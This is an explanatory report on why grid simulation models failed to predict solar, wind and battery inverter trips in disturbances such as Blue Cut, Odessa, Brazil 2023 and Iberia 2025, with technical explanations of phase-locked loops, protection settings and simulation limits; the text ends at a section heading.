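# Solar, Wind and Battery Inverters: Why Grid Models Failed to Predict Their Behavior, and What This Means for Controllers Trained in Simulation

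## What is an inverter-based plant, and how is it represented in a simulation?

An inverter-based plant is a solar, wind or battery plant that feeds the grid through power electronics run by software. US regulators call it an inverter-based resource. Before such a plant connects, engineers simulate what it will do when a line fails or a large generator disconnects nearby. They need a dynamic model for this, which is a set of equations and settings that predict how the plant's output changes in the seconds after a disturbance. The plant's owner supplies the model, usually with a lot of help from the inverter manufacturer, and the engineers who study the grid have to take much of it on trust.

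The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the US agency that certified NERC for that job and must approve its standards. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of Texas, and the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs Australia's main power grids and markets. In a 2024 industry alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, NERC counted ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total, and it named poor models and studies as contributing causes. These events also matter for controllers trained by machine learning in a grid simulator, because such a controller can learn only from behavior that the simulator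 includes.

### From the panels to the point of interconnection

Solar panels produce direct current, which flows into a dc bus, a pair of conductors with capacitors across them to steady the voltage. The bus feeds the inverter, whose transistors switch on and off thousands of times a second to convert the direct current to alternating current. A transformer beside the inverter raises the voltage. Feeders carry the output of dozens or hundreds of inverters to the plant's substation, where a larger transformer raises the voltage again. A tie-line then carries the power to the point of interconnection, where ownership passes from the generator owner to the transmission owner, according to NERC's *An Introduction to Inverter-Based Resources on the Bulk Power System* (2023). Battery plants share this layout from the inverter onward, as do modern wind plants, with some extra machinery.

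Control signals run the other way, from the plant controller to the inverters. The controller measures voltage, frequency and power flow near the point of interconnection, compares them with its targets, and sends the inverters commands for active power (which does the work) and reactive power (which moves back and forth within each cycle and supports the voltage). This loop is slow. In a large disturbance, the plant controller freezes and the fast controls inside each inverter take over, according to the *Inverter-Based Resources Power Plant Modeling and Validation Guideline* from WECC, the regional reliability body for the western grid.

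Most inverters now in service are grid-following. As Hoke (2025), in *Inverter-Based Resources*, a presentation for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, describes them, they track a voltage wave that already exists on the grid and inject current in step with it. The software therefore needs the angle of that wave at every instant, and the phase-locked loop supplies it. The loop keeps a running estimate of the angle, θ_est, and uses it to calculate the part of the measured voltage that stands at right angles to the estimate:

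v_q = V sin(θ_grid − θ_est)

v_q is zero when the loop's estimate of the grid angle is right, and positive when the grid is ahead of the estimate. When v_q is positive, the loop raises its frequency estimate by K_p·v_q + K_i∫v_q dt until the error disappears. The manufacturer chooses the gains K_p and K_i. A fault can shift the angle of the grid voltage abruptly, and the inverter then injects its current at the wrong angle until the loop catches up.

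Current limits exist because the transistors overheat almost at once if they carry much more than their rated current. Suppose the voltage at the inverter falls to half. Full power would then require twice the rated current, so the software has to divide the current the hardware allows between active current I_p and reactive current I_q. With a limit of 1.1 times rated current, the two must satisfy I_p² + I_q² ≤ 1.1², where both are multiples of rated current. An inverter set to prioritize reactive current, and injecting 0.9 of it, has about 0.63 left for active current, which at half voltage yields 32% of rated power. The same inverter set to prioritize active current could deliver 55%.

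Protection functions shut the inverter down when a measured quantity, such as voltage, current or frequency on the ac side or reverse current on the dc side, leaves its permitted range. In *Momentary Cessation*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Guttromson and Behnke (2020) distinguish a trip from a momentary cessation. In a trip, a contactor or circuit breaker disconnects the inverter, which reconnects only after a reset, well after the grid has recovered from the fault. In momentary cessation, the inverter stays connected but stops its current while the voltage is outside a set range, then resumes automatically after a delay, sometimes ramping up slowly.

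### What happens in a fault

A fault is a short circuit, which can happen when lightning or wildfire smoke lets current jump between conductors. Relays detect the fault and open the circuit breakers at the ends of the line. If this protection works as designed, the fault ends quickly and engineers call it normally cleared. WECC gives 3 to 9 cycles as the typical duration of the faults that planners study, or 50 to 150 milliseconds on a 60 Hz grid.

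The voltage dip spreads far beyond the faulted line, reaching plants many kilometers away. Planners expect those plants to ride through the fault, which means staying connected and supporting the grid during the fault and after it clears. Such faults are routine, and the grid is designed to withstand losing the one line that the breakers disconnected, but not every solar plant in the region within the same tenth of a second. That is a realistic worry because many plants use the same inverters with the same settings, so whatever trips one may trip the rest. For this reason, NERC describes the large disturbances it has analyzed as common mode failures, and it considers the older practice of assessing each generator individually increasingly obsolete.

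Spinning generators can trip too, since their pumps and other auxiliary equipment can be sensitive, but their response to a fault comes mostly from physics rather than programming. The rotor is a large mass coupled magnetically to the grid. When the voltage collapses, the generator's current surges to between four and seven times its rated value, Hoke notes. An inverter's current barely rises above its rating. How much reactive current it injects, how soon, and whether it stops altogether depend on its code, and manufacturers keep most of the details of that code private.

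The equations of a synchronous machine, the standard spinning generator, have been in textbooks for generations, and engineers can measure most of its parameters. An accurate model of an inverter, however, has to reproduce the behavior of a computer program, which a firmware update can change without any change to the hardware.

### Two kinds of simulation

Planners have long relied on positive-sequence simulation. Any three unequal phase voltages can be written as the sum of three balanced sets, called the positive, negative and zero sequences. In normal operation almost everything is in the positive sequence, so these programs keep that set and drop the others. They also track the size and angle of an averaged wave instead of the wave itself. This greatly reduces the computation and lets a planner simulate a whole interconnection, with thousands of generators, for the 20 to 30 seconds that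 matter. WECC specifies time steps of 1 to 10 milliseconds for its models and considers the models valid for phenomena between roughly 0.1 and 10 Hz.

This leaves out whatever happens within a cycle and most of the detail of an unbalanced fault. Both omissions matter for inverters. A 60 Hz cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds, and Hoke points out that inverter controls act on instantaneous voltages and can react in well under one cycle. Most grid faults are unbalanced, according to NERC's *Electromagnetic Transient Modeling for BPS-Connected Inverter-Based Resources* (2023).

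Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation computes the actual waveform of each phase in steps of microseconds. It can include the phase-locked loop, the inner current controls and protection that acts on a distorted wave. Such short steps take a lot of computing time. Simulating ten seconds of grid behavior takes a million steps at 10 microseconds, compared with 2,000 at 5 milliseconds. Engineers therefore tend to apply EMT simulation to one plant or one weak part of the grid, and replace everything beyond it with a simplified equivalent. They usually lump the plant's inverters together as well.

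A model's quality depends on more than the type of simulation. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, cautions that a positive-sequence model may be sufficient, that having an EMT model does not guarantee quality, and that the choice of parameters matters greatly in both. An EMT model that omits a protection function will miss the trips that function causes, however small the time step.

### Standard library models and user-defined models

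Within positive-sequence programs a planner can represent a plant in either of two ways. A standard library model is a public block diagram that anyone can use, fitted to a particular product by the choice of parameter values. The western grid's version, now common across North America, has three main blocks:

- The plant-control block (REPC) takes the voltage, frequency and power flow at a point such as the point of interconnection and produces commands for active and reactive power.
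- The electrical-control block (REEC) turns those commands, together with the voltage at the inverter's terminals, into commands for active and reactive current. The current limits and the priority setting are here.
- The converter block (REGC) turns the current commands into current injected into the simulated network. The program then solves the network for new voltages, which go back to the other blocks.

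The converter block in the diagram is heavily simplified. Its original version, REGC_A, has no phase-locked loop and represents the fast current control as a lag, set to 0.02 seconds in WECC's illustrative settings for a 104.5 MW solar plant. A newer version, REGC_C, has a generic phase-locked loop, but WECC's guideline lists it as not yet approved for use on the western grid. Separate add-on models represent protection. One equivalent generator commonly represents all the inverters of a type, although voltage can differ significantly between the nearest and furthest inverters in a large plant. WECC does not recommend these simplified models for judging whether a plant will ride through a fault.

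A user-defined model is written for a single product, usually by its manufacturer. In the early 2000s the industry had only user-defined models. According to WECC, this became unworkable because nondisclosure agreements often kept planners from sharing the models, and the growing collection was hard to debug. The library models were developed in response, mostly between 2010 and 2014. User-defined models can still represent a product's particular controls and protection more accurately, and utilities may ask for both kinds. But a user-defined model for a positive-sequence program has the same limitations as the program. For EMT studies of specific plants, NERC recommends only equipment-specific models, many of which contain the manufacturer's control code in a form that the user cannot read.

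### From the manufacturer to the planner

The manufacturer supplies a model of the inverter, and another company often supplies the model of the plant controller. The generator owner, or a consultant working for it, combines these with a model of the feeders and transformers and enters the settings for the site. The owner then sends the assembled model to the transmission planner, the body that studies whether the grid stays stable. NERC recommends that planners ask for written attestations from the manufacturer for each piece of equipment and from the owner for the whole plant.

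The planner uses this model to decide whether the plant may connect and which grid reinforcements or changes of settings must come first. Long-term assessments of the grid also use it. So do operators when they set day-to-day limits on how much power may flow across a region, because their models are supposed to be consistent with the planning model. If the model is too optimistic, all of these decisions err in the same direction.

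Most studies of a plant are done before it is built. Slides from a NERC workshop, *Reliable IBR Integration and Milestone 3 of FERC Order 901* (2025), set out the intended order under the heading "Perfect World". The owner requests a connection and submits an accurate model, the planner studies it, the owner builds the plant with equipment that matches the model, and a commissioning test confirms the match. Of the 190 transmission planners and planning coordinators (who oversee planning across wider areas) covered in the same workshop, half required EMT models specific to the equipment and site, but only 19% had the tools and staff to carry out EMT analysis effectively.

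A model can also be wrong about how a plant behaves during a fault even after the planner has accepted it. Williams explains in *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027* that, under the standards in force early in 2026, the planner had 90 days to tell the owner whether a model was usable. A model is usable if it runs in the planner's software, which means, for instance, that it starts without errors and holds steady when nothing disturbs it.

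### Verification and validation

Engineers long used "verification" and "validation" loosely. NERC's 2023 EMT guideline used "verification" to mean checking that a model meets performance and quality requirements. FERC settled the terms in February 2026 by approving two definitions proposed by NERC in its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards*.

Model verification now means reviewing the documentation on a plant's design and settings to confirm that the model's structure and parameter values "are representative of the equipment or facility design and settings". Model validation means "comparing simulation results with measurements" to judge how closely the model's behavior matches the plant's measured behavior.

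NERC changed who was responsible for validating models while it was drafting the new standard, MOD-026-2. NERC's *Verifications of Models and Data for Generators* (2025), the drafting team's slides from March, assigned validation to the transmission planner. By August, the plant's owner had to supply a model that was both verified and validated.

An invented case shows how a model can pass verification and fail validation. A 100 MW solar plant's settings sheet lists an overvoltage trip at 1.3 times rated voltage, with no delay. The model's trip setting and all its other parameters match the documents, so the reviewer approves it. Months later, breakers clear a nearby fault, causing a voltage spike that lasts about a millisecond. The inverters measure voltage sample by sample, so they trip, and the plant's output falls to zero. The model uses voltage averaged over a cycle, so when an engineer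 feeds the recorded event into it, the averaged voltage stays well below 1.3 times the rated value and the simulated plant keeps producing 100 MW.

MOD-026-2 requires owners to verify the protection functions that can trip a plant, but not to validate them, according to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard* (2025).

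## What happened in the field that the models had not predicted?

### The Blue Cut fire, August 2016

On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire broke out in the Cajon Pass, northeast of Los Angeles, and spread toward a corridor of high-voltage lines. It caused fifteen line faults that day, thirteen of them on 500 kV lines owned by Southern California Edison. Breakers cleared every fault normally. But at 11:45 a.m. a short circuit between two phases lasted 2.49 cycles, or about 42 milliseconds, and 26 solar plants with inverters from ten manufacturers lost nearly 1,200 MW of output. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the plants stopped producing in response to the disturbance; the fault had not cut any of them off from the grid.

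Inverters supplying about 700 MW tripped because they calculated that the grid's frequency had fallen to 57 Hz or below. On a 60 Hz grid, a real drop of that size would mean a catastrophic shortage of generation, but the lowest frequency recorded on the western grid that morning was 59.867 Hz. The fault had distorted the voltage wave and shifted its phase, which made the inverters' phase-locked loops calculate a false frequency. The inverters were set to trip after only 10 milliseconds, less than one cycle of the wave they were measuring.

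The manufacturers traced the cause by playing waveform recordings from nearby substations into their inverters. One type of inverter measured a frequency far below the true value and very close to the 57 Hz trip setting. The test did not quite reproduce the trip, but no other explanation accounts for inverters reporting a low frequency when the grid's frequency was not low.

Another 450 MW or so came from momentary cessation. Most of the inverters then installed would stop their current whenever the voltage went below 90% or above 110% of its rated value. By default they waited between 50 milliseconds and a second after the voltage recovered before starting again, which sounds harmless. On August 16, however, they took about two minutes to ramp back to their earlier output. Roughly 100 MW more tripped on excess dc current just after momentary cessation began, and the manufacturers had not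 found out why when NERC published its findings. (The three figures are rounded, and add up to slightly more than the measured total of 1,178 MW.)

The inverters had mostly operated as they were set to, and the settings could be traced to written standards and agreements. In NERC's ride-through standard at the time, PRC-024-2, a table for the western grid listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 Hz. NERC meant that a plant could trip at that point if it needed to protect its equipment, but many manufacturers thought it had to trip. The standard also defined a range of voltages and frequencies in which plants must not trip. Some manufacturers and owners thought momentary cessation was allowed there because the inverter stays connected. Some connection agreements in California explicitly allowed plants to stop injecting current during a fault.

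Product certification also encouraged inverters to disconnect quickly. The US electrical code required solar developers to install inverters with a safety certification that drew on IEEE 1547, a standard for generators of up to 10 MW on local distribution networks. Early versions of the standard favored quick disconnection so that a small generator would not keep part of the network live after it had been cut off from the rest. Many manufacturers used those requirements as the default for inverters in plants of 100 MW or more, even though the grid needed those plants to stay connected.

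A planner could therefore have found the 57 Hz setting by asking for it, but discovering what it would do in a fault would have been much harder. The library's original converter block has no phase-locked loop, so it cannot reproduce this error in measuring a distorted wave. With an averaged voltage whose frequency stayed near 60 Hz, a 57 Hz trip would have seemed unlikely to operate.

Measurements had not given much warning either, and inverters had probably been behaving like this for a while before anyone noticed. Once Southern California Edison and CAISO, the California grid operator, knew what to look for, they found eleven such incidents between August 2016 and May 2017, with losses from 30 MW to 1,178 MW. Their figures came from a monitoring system that took a reading about once every four seconds, which can miss an inverter that stops for half a second and recovers. NERC cautions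 that the true losses may have been larger and that some events may not appear in the data at all.

Grid simulations could show the effects of momentary cessation only once someone knew to include it. The investigators then simulated it on a western grid with much more solar power, and found that a single transmission fault could pull the voltage below 90% at about 7,200 MW of inverters, roughly six times the loss on August 16. They recommended that inverters return to full output within five seconds, to keep the frequency well above the level at which relays start disconnecting customers.

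The false frequency trips were easy to fix. The manufacturer whose inverters had misread the frequency agreed with CAISO to add a five-second delay before a low-frequency trip and a two-second delay before a high-frequency trip, long enough for any distortion from a fault to pass. Momentary cessation was harder to remove. At least one manufacturer estimated that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep injecting current when voltage fell below 90%, and some of the inverters in service came from companies that no longer existed.

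### The events that followed

The losses continued, but the false frequency reading was never again the main cause in a large disturbance. The figures below come mainly from NERC's event reports.

| Event | Date | Trigger | Output lost | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canyon 2 Fire, California | October 9, 2017 | Two line faults during a wildfire | About 900 MW | Momentary cessation; trips on very brief overvoltage |
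| Angeles Forest, California | April 20, 2018 | Transmission line fault | 877 MW | Momentary cessation; inverter protection trips |
| Palmdale Roost, California | May 11, 2018 | Transmission line fault | 711 MW | Momentary cessation; inverter protection trips |
| San Fernando, California | July 7, 2020 | Faults on 230 kV lines | About 1,000 MW | Momentary cessation; slow recovery; inverter trips |
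| Odessa, Texas | May 9, 2021 | Fault at a gas-fired plant | 1,112 MW of solar | Phase-locked loops losing track of the grid angle; overvoltage trips |
| California battery events | March 9 and April 6, 2022 | Transmission faults | Several hundred MW each time | Protection and control problems like those at solar plants |
| Odessa, Texas | June 4, 2022 | Fault cleared in three cycles | 1,711 MW of solar, 844 MW of synchronous generation | Trips on ac overcurrent and on jumps in voltage phase |
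| Southwest Utah | April 10, 2023 | Fault on a 345 kV line | 921 MW | Inverter protection trips, including ac overcurrent |

The amounts are only roughly comparable because investigators had better recordings in later years and did not always count brief dips the same way. Still, the triggers are surprisingly ordinary.

In 2021 the problem appeared in Texas. For the first few years it had looked specific to California, perhaps because of local equipment and contracts. The event at Odessa was the first widespread loss of solar output in the separate Texas grid, and it affected plants up to 200 miles from the fault, according to NERC's *Odessa Disturbance*. NERC's *2022 CA BESS Disturbance Report* (2023) covers two events in which both battery and solar plants in California responded badly. The inverter, which both kinds of plant use, was the part that failed.

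### Odessa, June 2022

The largest of these events began early in the afternoon of June 4, 2022, again near Odessa in west Texas. The breakers cleared the fault in three cycles, or 50 milliseconds. Solar plants lost 1,711 MW. Synchronous plants lost another 844 MW, partly near Odessa and partly at Edinburg, at the southern tip of the state.

The Texas grid has only limited links to its neighbors, so it had to absorb the loss of 2,555 MW by itself. Frequency fell to 59.706 Hz and took 80 seconds to return to 60 Hz (ERCOT, 2022). ERCOT's reserves responded, and large electricity users who are paid to disconnect in an emergency cut demand by 1,116 MW. If frequency had fallen to 59.3 Hz, relays would have begun disconnecting customers who had not agreed to it.

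NERC sets a design limit for sudden losses on each grid. In Texas it was 2,750 MW, enough to cover the simultaneous failure of the two largest generating units. The event came within 195 MW of this limit. One solar site alone lost 295 MW, according to ERCOT's (2022) slides on the event, so one more plant of that size with the same weakness would have taken Texas past the loss its reserves were designed for. Customers would not necessarily have lost power above the limit, since it includes some margin, but nobody had planned for a routine fault to use up 93% of it.

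The same slides show that fourteen solar sites each lost more than 10 MW, and nine of them had also cut output in the 2021 event. Six sites with inverters from one manufacturer accounted for 1,116 MW, or 65% of the solar loss. NERC had been warning about this kind of common mode failure.

Different plants failed for different reasons, so no single feature missing from the models could have accounted for the whole event. ERCOT attributed 445 MW of lost output at three sites to excess AC current, and 385 MW at another three to protection that reacts when the phase of the voltage jumps. The remaining 880 MW or so fell into six other categories.

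ERCOT then checked whether the models on file would have predicted the losses. It used playback, in which an engineer feeds the voltage and frequency recorded during a disturbance into a plant's model and compares the simulated output with the plant's actual output. ERCOT did this with the positive-sequence models of six affected plants, identified as B, E, P, R, S and T in NERC's December 2022 report on the disturbance. Together these plants had lost 833 MW, nearly half of the solar total, but none of their models showed a notable reduction in output.

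In an ordinary grid study, a wrong prediction about one plant can come from an error elsewhere, such as a badly modeled line or load that gives the plant the wrong voltage. Playback avoids this problem by feeding the real, recorded voltage into the plant models. The errors therefore had to come from the plant models or from the kind of signal fed into them. The test cannot settle much about the signal's role. Even a model with the right trip threshold could miss a trip, because averaging the signal may hide the spike or phase jump that caused it.

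All six were also plants already known to have failed, so six wrong models out of six do not show how often models are wrong across Texas. Most solar plants there may well have behaved as their models predicted. But models that are right about the plants that stay on and wrong about the ones that trip are of little use to a planner, because the plants that trip determine the outcome of a stability study.

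ERCOT could not confirm that any model submitted by the affected plants, whether positive-sequence or EMT, could reproduce the causes of the losses. Some of the EMT models may have contained the relevant protection, but no one had shown whether they did. The uncertainty is disturbing because ERCOT was already using these models, the plants had gone through the connection process, and the first Odessa event had put the whole region on notice a year earlier.

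As part of its follow-up work, ERCOT wanted new models from every plant that had performed badly, "whether a fix was made or not", so that the models would show the plants' actual performance. Owners understandably tend to submit a model of the plant as it ought to work. But if a plant has an unrepaired defect that trips it during faults, an accurate model has to trip too.

### Brazil, August 2023

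In North America, the losses stayed within what the reserves could handle, and the model errors did little harm. The consequences were worse in Brazil. On August 15, 2023, a 500 kV line between Quixadá and Fortaleza, in the northeastern state of Ceará, opened at its Quixadá end when it should not have. The line was operating within its limits. When a line opens, its power moves onto other lines, which then consume more reactive power, and the voltage in the area drops. Nearby wind and solar plants were supposed to inject reactive power to hold the voltage up.

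Engineers at ONS, Brazil's national grid operator, simulated the blackout using the models that plant owners had supplied beforehand. In the simulation, the generators near the line that opened first injected reactive power and the voltage stabilized, according to the trade outlet Canal Solar's report on ONS's meeting with the companies. In the field, the plants' voltage controls delivered much less reactive power. The voltage in the northeast collapsed, other lines opened in a cascade, and regions of the country fell out of step with each other. ONS put the interrupted load at 22,547 MW, a figure quoted by Pina, Serrão and colleagues (2025) in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2025*. More than a third of Brazilians lost electricity.

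According to Canal Solar, ONS's final report named the performance of these voltage controls as the main cause of the blackout. ONS has a stake in that conclusion. It had tested the owners' models in its own simulations and operated the grid on the assumption that they were right, so a finding that the data were wrong shifts part of the blame to the companies that supplied them. The finding is still credible because fault recorders and synchronized measuring units captured what the plants did. ONS also could reproduce the blackout only with new information that the owners sent in afterward, which differed from what they had submitted before.

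ONS mainly found that plants gave too little voltage support, whereas the models of the Odessa events in Texas had missed protection trips and other sudden losses of output. A weak response is probably easier to overlook. A simulated plant that injects reactive power when the voltage falls looks normal, and only measurements would show that the real plant may inject half as much or respond too late. The disturbance also involved no short circuit, so the severe waveform distortion caused by a nearby fault cannot explain this failure.

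Seven ONS engineers analyzed the event in *Dynamic Analysis of the August 15th, 2023 Partial Blackout* (Pestana, Torres and colleagues, 2026), a paper for CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers. They consider the gap between simulated and actual responses decisive for how severe the blackout became. They put the lost load slightly higher, at more than 23 GW. The paper also describes how ONS used the field records to adjust the models until the simulation followed the event more closely.

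That adjustment was necessary, but it is limited evidence that the new models are right. A model with enough adjustable parameters can match this disturbance, in which voltage fell, and still be wrong about one in which voltage rises. ONS seems to have treated the adjusted models as a stopgap. It added them to its official database for operating studies and reduced how much power could flow between regions, as the business outlet Mercado&Consumo reported from a draft of the findings. Lower transfer limits give the grid more margin if plants underperform, whatever the reason.

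According to Pestana and colleagues, ONS later revised its technical requirements for wind and solar plants, tightened validation and commissioning, and began asking for EMT models. In 2026 Brazil published guidelines for validating plant models.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The published findings on the Iberian blackout do not establish that the plants' models were wrong, so the case has to be kept separate from Odessa and Brazil. The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed completely at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, after a chain of generators had disconnected themselves. The system had a great deal of solar power, and commentators blamed renewables within hours.

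A 49-member expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, investigated the blackout. ENTSO-E's website summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), lists the causes as a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid cuts in output, generator disconnections and uneven stabilizing capabilities. It does not list a mismatch between submitted models and actual plants.

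What went wrong was a runaway rise in voltage. Generators can lower the voltage around them by absorbing reactive power, and many Spanish solar and wind plants did absorb it, but in a fixed ratio to their active power and without regard to the voltage. The ratio follows from the power factor, pf, which is the share of a plant's total (apparent) power that does useful work:

Q = P tan(arccos pf)

Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW in the minute before the collapse. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant's reactive power is about 0.2 times its active power, so Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the cut removed about 100 megavars of absorption (a megavar is the unit of reactive power that corresponds to a megawatt). The plants were therefore doing less to hold the voltage down as it rose.

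The disconnections began at 12:32:57, when an overvoltage relay near Granada tripped a transformer that connected 355 MW of generation. That generation had been absorbing 165 megavars, so losing it pushed the voltage up further. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and another 928 MW disconnected in several provinces almost immediately afterward. Every trip removed more absorption and brought other relays closer to their limits. Conventional generators contributed to the problem too, because some had not been delivering the voltage control that Spanish rules required. Operators also had to switch the shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand.

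The closest finding to the North American ones concerns protection settings. ENTSO-E's press briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), state that many settings "diverged from applicable requirements or were not aligned with system needs". According to a summary of the full report in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, some plants tripped at voltages they should have tolerated, and some did so without any time delay. These are differences between the equipment and the rules, which do not imply a difference between the equipment and the grid operator's model of it. A plant with an illegal trip setting could have had an accurate model that included the same setting.

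The panel recommends that European operators share dynamic models of the grid and save a common snapshot of the grid model immediately after any major event, so that everyone can simulate the same conditions. In the briefing slides, modeling appears only under the heading of oscillations. The panel also relied on simulation for some of its main conclusions, namely that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, and that more spinning mass on the grid would not have prevented Spain and Portugal from losing synchronism with the rest of Europe.

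In a statement issued the day the final report was published, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2026) said that, according to the report, all the analyses carried out had shown the system meeting every security criterion in the regulations. The company was defending its own conduct, so it had good reason to stress this. If that is right, the studies found no problem on a day when the grid collapsed, which seems similar to what happened in Brazil. But a study can also miss a danger because it was not designed to check for it. Albustami and Taha point out that two common checks, the distance to voltage collapse and the voltages on the transmission grid after a single failure, ignore the overvoltage relays inside power plants. Just before the Granada trip, the 400 kV grid there was at 417.9 kV, well below the Spanish limit of 435 kV.

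## Why do standard grid simulations miss these trips?

Faults cut solar output in California in 2016 and 2017, but according to Guttromson and Behnke, the planners' models of the western grid had indicated that no large solar plant should lose any output. Some of those models had the wrong settings. But even with correct settings, they would have missed many of the trips, because a positive-sequence simulation does not calculate the quantity that made the inverter trip. That quantity may be a single sample of one phase's voltage, or the difference between two voltages on the dc bus. Whether a simulation can predict a trip therefore depends on which quantity the inverter's protection measures and over how long.

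### False frequency readings

An inverter calculates the grid's frequency from how fast the angle of the voltage wave advances, so a jump in the angle looks like a change in frequency. Faults cause these jumps. The jump is larger in a short circuit between two phases, because the voltages of those phases move toward each other. It gets smaller with distance from the fault. The waveform NERC published from the Blue Cut fire contains four of these jumps.

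If the angle jumps by Δφ degrees and the device measures over a window of T seconds, it calculates a frequency of

f = 60 + Δφ / (360 T)

If the wave jumps back by 20 degrees, the frequency calculated over one 60 Hz cycle is 60 − (20/360) × 60 = 56.7 Hz, although the grid is still running at 60 Hz. Calculated over ten cycles, it is 59.7 Hz.

The inverters at Blue Cut tripped at 57 Hz after 10 milliseconds. With a one-cycle window, a backward jump of 18 degrees is enough to reach that threshold. The false reading lasts until the jump leaves the window 16.7 milliseconds later, and by then the inverter has tripped. With a ten-cycle window, the jump would have to be 180 degrees, which would turn the wave upside down. The manufacturer's remedy, a five-second delay, works differently: the reading can still dip to 56.7 Hz, but it recovers long before the delay runs out. (A real phase-locked loop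 does not use a plain window, and its reading depends on its gains, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not reconstruct the event.)

The voltage angle in a positive-sequence simulation can jump from one time step to the next. On a 60 Hz grid, a backward jump of 20 degrees in a 5-millisecond step lowers the calculated frequency by about 11 Hz, to 49 Hz. This drop is an artifact of the step size, so programs smooth the calculated frequency. The smoothed value has little in common with what a fast inverter measures on a distorted wave.

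Relays that disconnect whole feeders, with all their inverters, made the same error at Odessa in 2022. NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance* (2023), a set of webinar slides, gives their setting as 57.5 Hz with no delay. A 15-degree phase jump measured over one cycle would reach that setting. The grid's frequency never went below about 59.7 Hz, yet local readings briefly reached 58.83 Hz. One plant's owner later lengthened the relay's measurement window to ten cycles, according to a list of repairs from ERCOT (2022). With that window, a jump would have to be 150 degrees to reach the setting.

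Simplified plant models can also miss feeder trips. A model that combines all the inverters into one equivalent generator has no separate feeders to disconnect, and NERC found that modelers often leave out feeder protection.

### Losing the grid angle

After a 20-degree jump, the phase-locked loop's error signal v_q rises to about a third of the voltage, since sin 20° is 0.34, and the loop takes time to find the new angle. Many inverters had a protection function that tripped them if the loop lost track of the grid's angle. The manufacturer decided how large an error to tolerate and for how long. These trips were the largest cause of lost output at Odessa in 2021. In the Canyon 2 fire of 2017, the same type of protection opened the main circuit breakers of one manufacturer's inverters, according to NERC and WECC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance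 Report* (2018).

The trip was avoidable. NERC and WECC recommended that an inverter hold the last reliable phase angle and keep injecting current until its phase-locked loop regains synchronism. The manufacturer whose inverters tripped in 2021 concluded that other protection already covered the same risk, and now disables the trip by default.

The standard library's original converter block has no phase-locked loop, so the simulated inverter always has the correct phase angle. Even a generic loop would need the manufacturer's gains and trip logic to fail to track the angle when the real loop does.

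### Mistaking a fault for an island

At Odessa in 2022, three sites tripped on phase-jump protection, which is easy to confuse with loss of synchronism. No inverter tripped on loss of synchronism itself. Phase-jump protection is a form of anti-islanding protection, meant to detect when a generator and some nearby customers have been cut off from the rest of the grid. The inverter trips if the angle between its voltage and current changes by more than 15 degrees within 500 milliseconds, which an ordinary fault can cause.

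Averaging over a longer window prevents false frequency readings because frequency is a rate, so the longer window dilutes a sudden jump in phase angle. It would not prevent phase-jump trips, because that protection compares angles directly and a 20-degree change remains 20 degrees. NERC, its Texas regional body and ERCOT recommended disabling phase-jump protection at all transmission-connected solar plants, and the local transmission owners confirmed that they did not rely on it.

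Positive-sequence simulation could in principle capture this trip. It calculates the angles of both voltage and current, so a manufacturer could write a user-defined model that compares them. The standard library's protection models act on the size and frequency of the voltage, so they would miss the trip. A user-defined model could still get some cases wrong, because in an unbalanced fault the angle of the positive-sequence voltage can shift by a different amount from the angle of each phase.

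### Overcurrent and overvoltage

Some protection acts within a small fraction of a cycle. The inverters that tripped on ac overcurrent at Odessa had thresholds of 1.4 and 1.5 times rated current and acted after 0.2 milliseconds, about one eightieth of a cycle. The inverters' own controls, rather than the grid, drove the current above the limit while reacting to the fault, and the protection then shut the inverters down. One large manufacturer's inverters accounted for most of these trips, and its engineers responded by changing how the transistors switch during a fault.

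A positive-sequence simulation with steps of 1 to 10 milliseconds cannot follow an event that lasts 0.2 milliseconds. Smaller steps would not help much, because standard library models represent the current control as working perfectly and so cannot show it failing. The control block calculates how much current to inject and caps the result at the current limit. If the limit is 1.1 times rated current, the simulated current stays near 1.1 and never approaches 1.4.

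Overvoltage trips tend to happen at the end of a fault. While the voltage is low, the inverter injects reactive current to raise it. When the breakers clear the fault, the voltage recovers, but the inverter keeps injecting that current for a moment and pushes the voltage too high. At Odessa, 1.25 times rated voltage for 0.2 milliseconds was enough to trip the inverters. The fixes ERCOT listed include higher trip thresholds and a lower "k-factor", which sets how much reactive current the inverter adds for a given dip in voltage.

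In one waveform recorded during the Canyon 2 fire, a spike kept the voltage above 1.1 times its normal peak for 1.67 milliseconds and above 1.4 times for only 1 millisecond. NERC's ride-through standard listed 1.2 times rated voltage as the level for an instantaneous trip. That level referred to the root-mean-square (RMS) voltage, a kind of average over the cycle, but many inverters compared it with individual voltage samples.

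If an otherwise normal wave rises to 1.4 for 1 millisecond at its crest, the RMS voltage over the full cycle increases by only about 6%. If the spike is on just one phase, the positive-sequence voltage increases by less than 2%, because the calculation also averages over the three phases. The simulation therefore uses a voltage of about 1.02 when the inverter trips on 1.4.

Where the voltage is measured also matters. NERC and WECC found that the voltage at the inverters was much higher than at the plant's metering point. They suspected that capacitors inside the plant, the voltage spike and momentary cessation were making each other worse, but could not explain the interaction without EMT studies. The ride-through standard set its limits at the point of interconnection, and the industry had no standard way to convert a voltage there into a voltage at the inverter during a fault, so a plant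 could meet the standard and still trip.

### Trouble on the dc side

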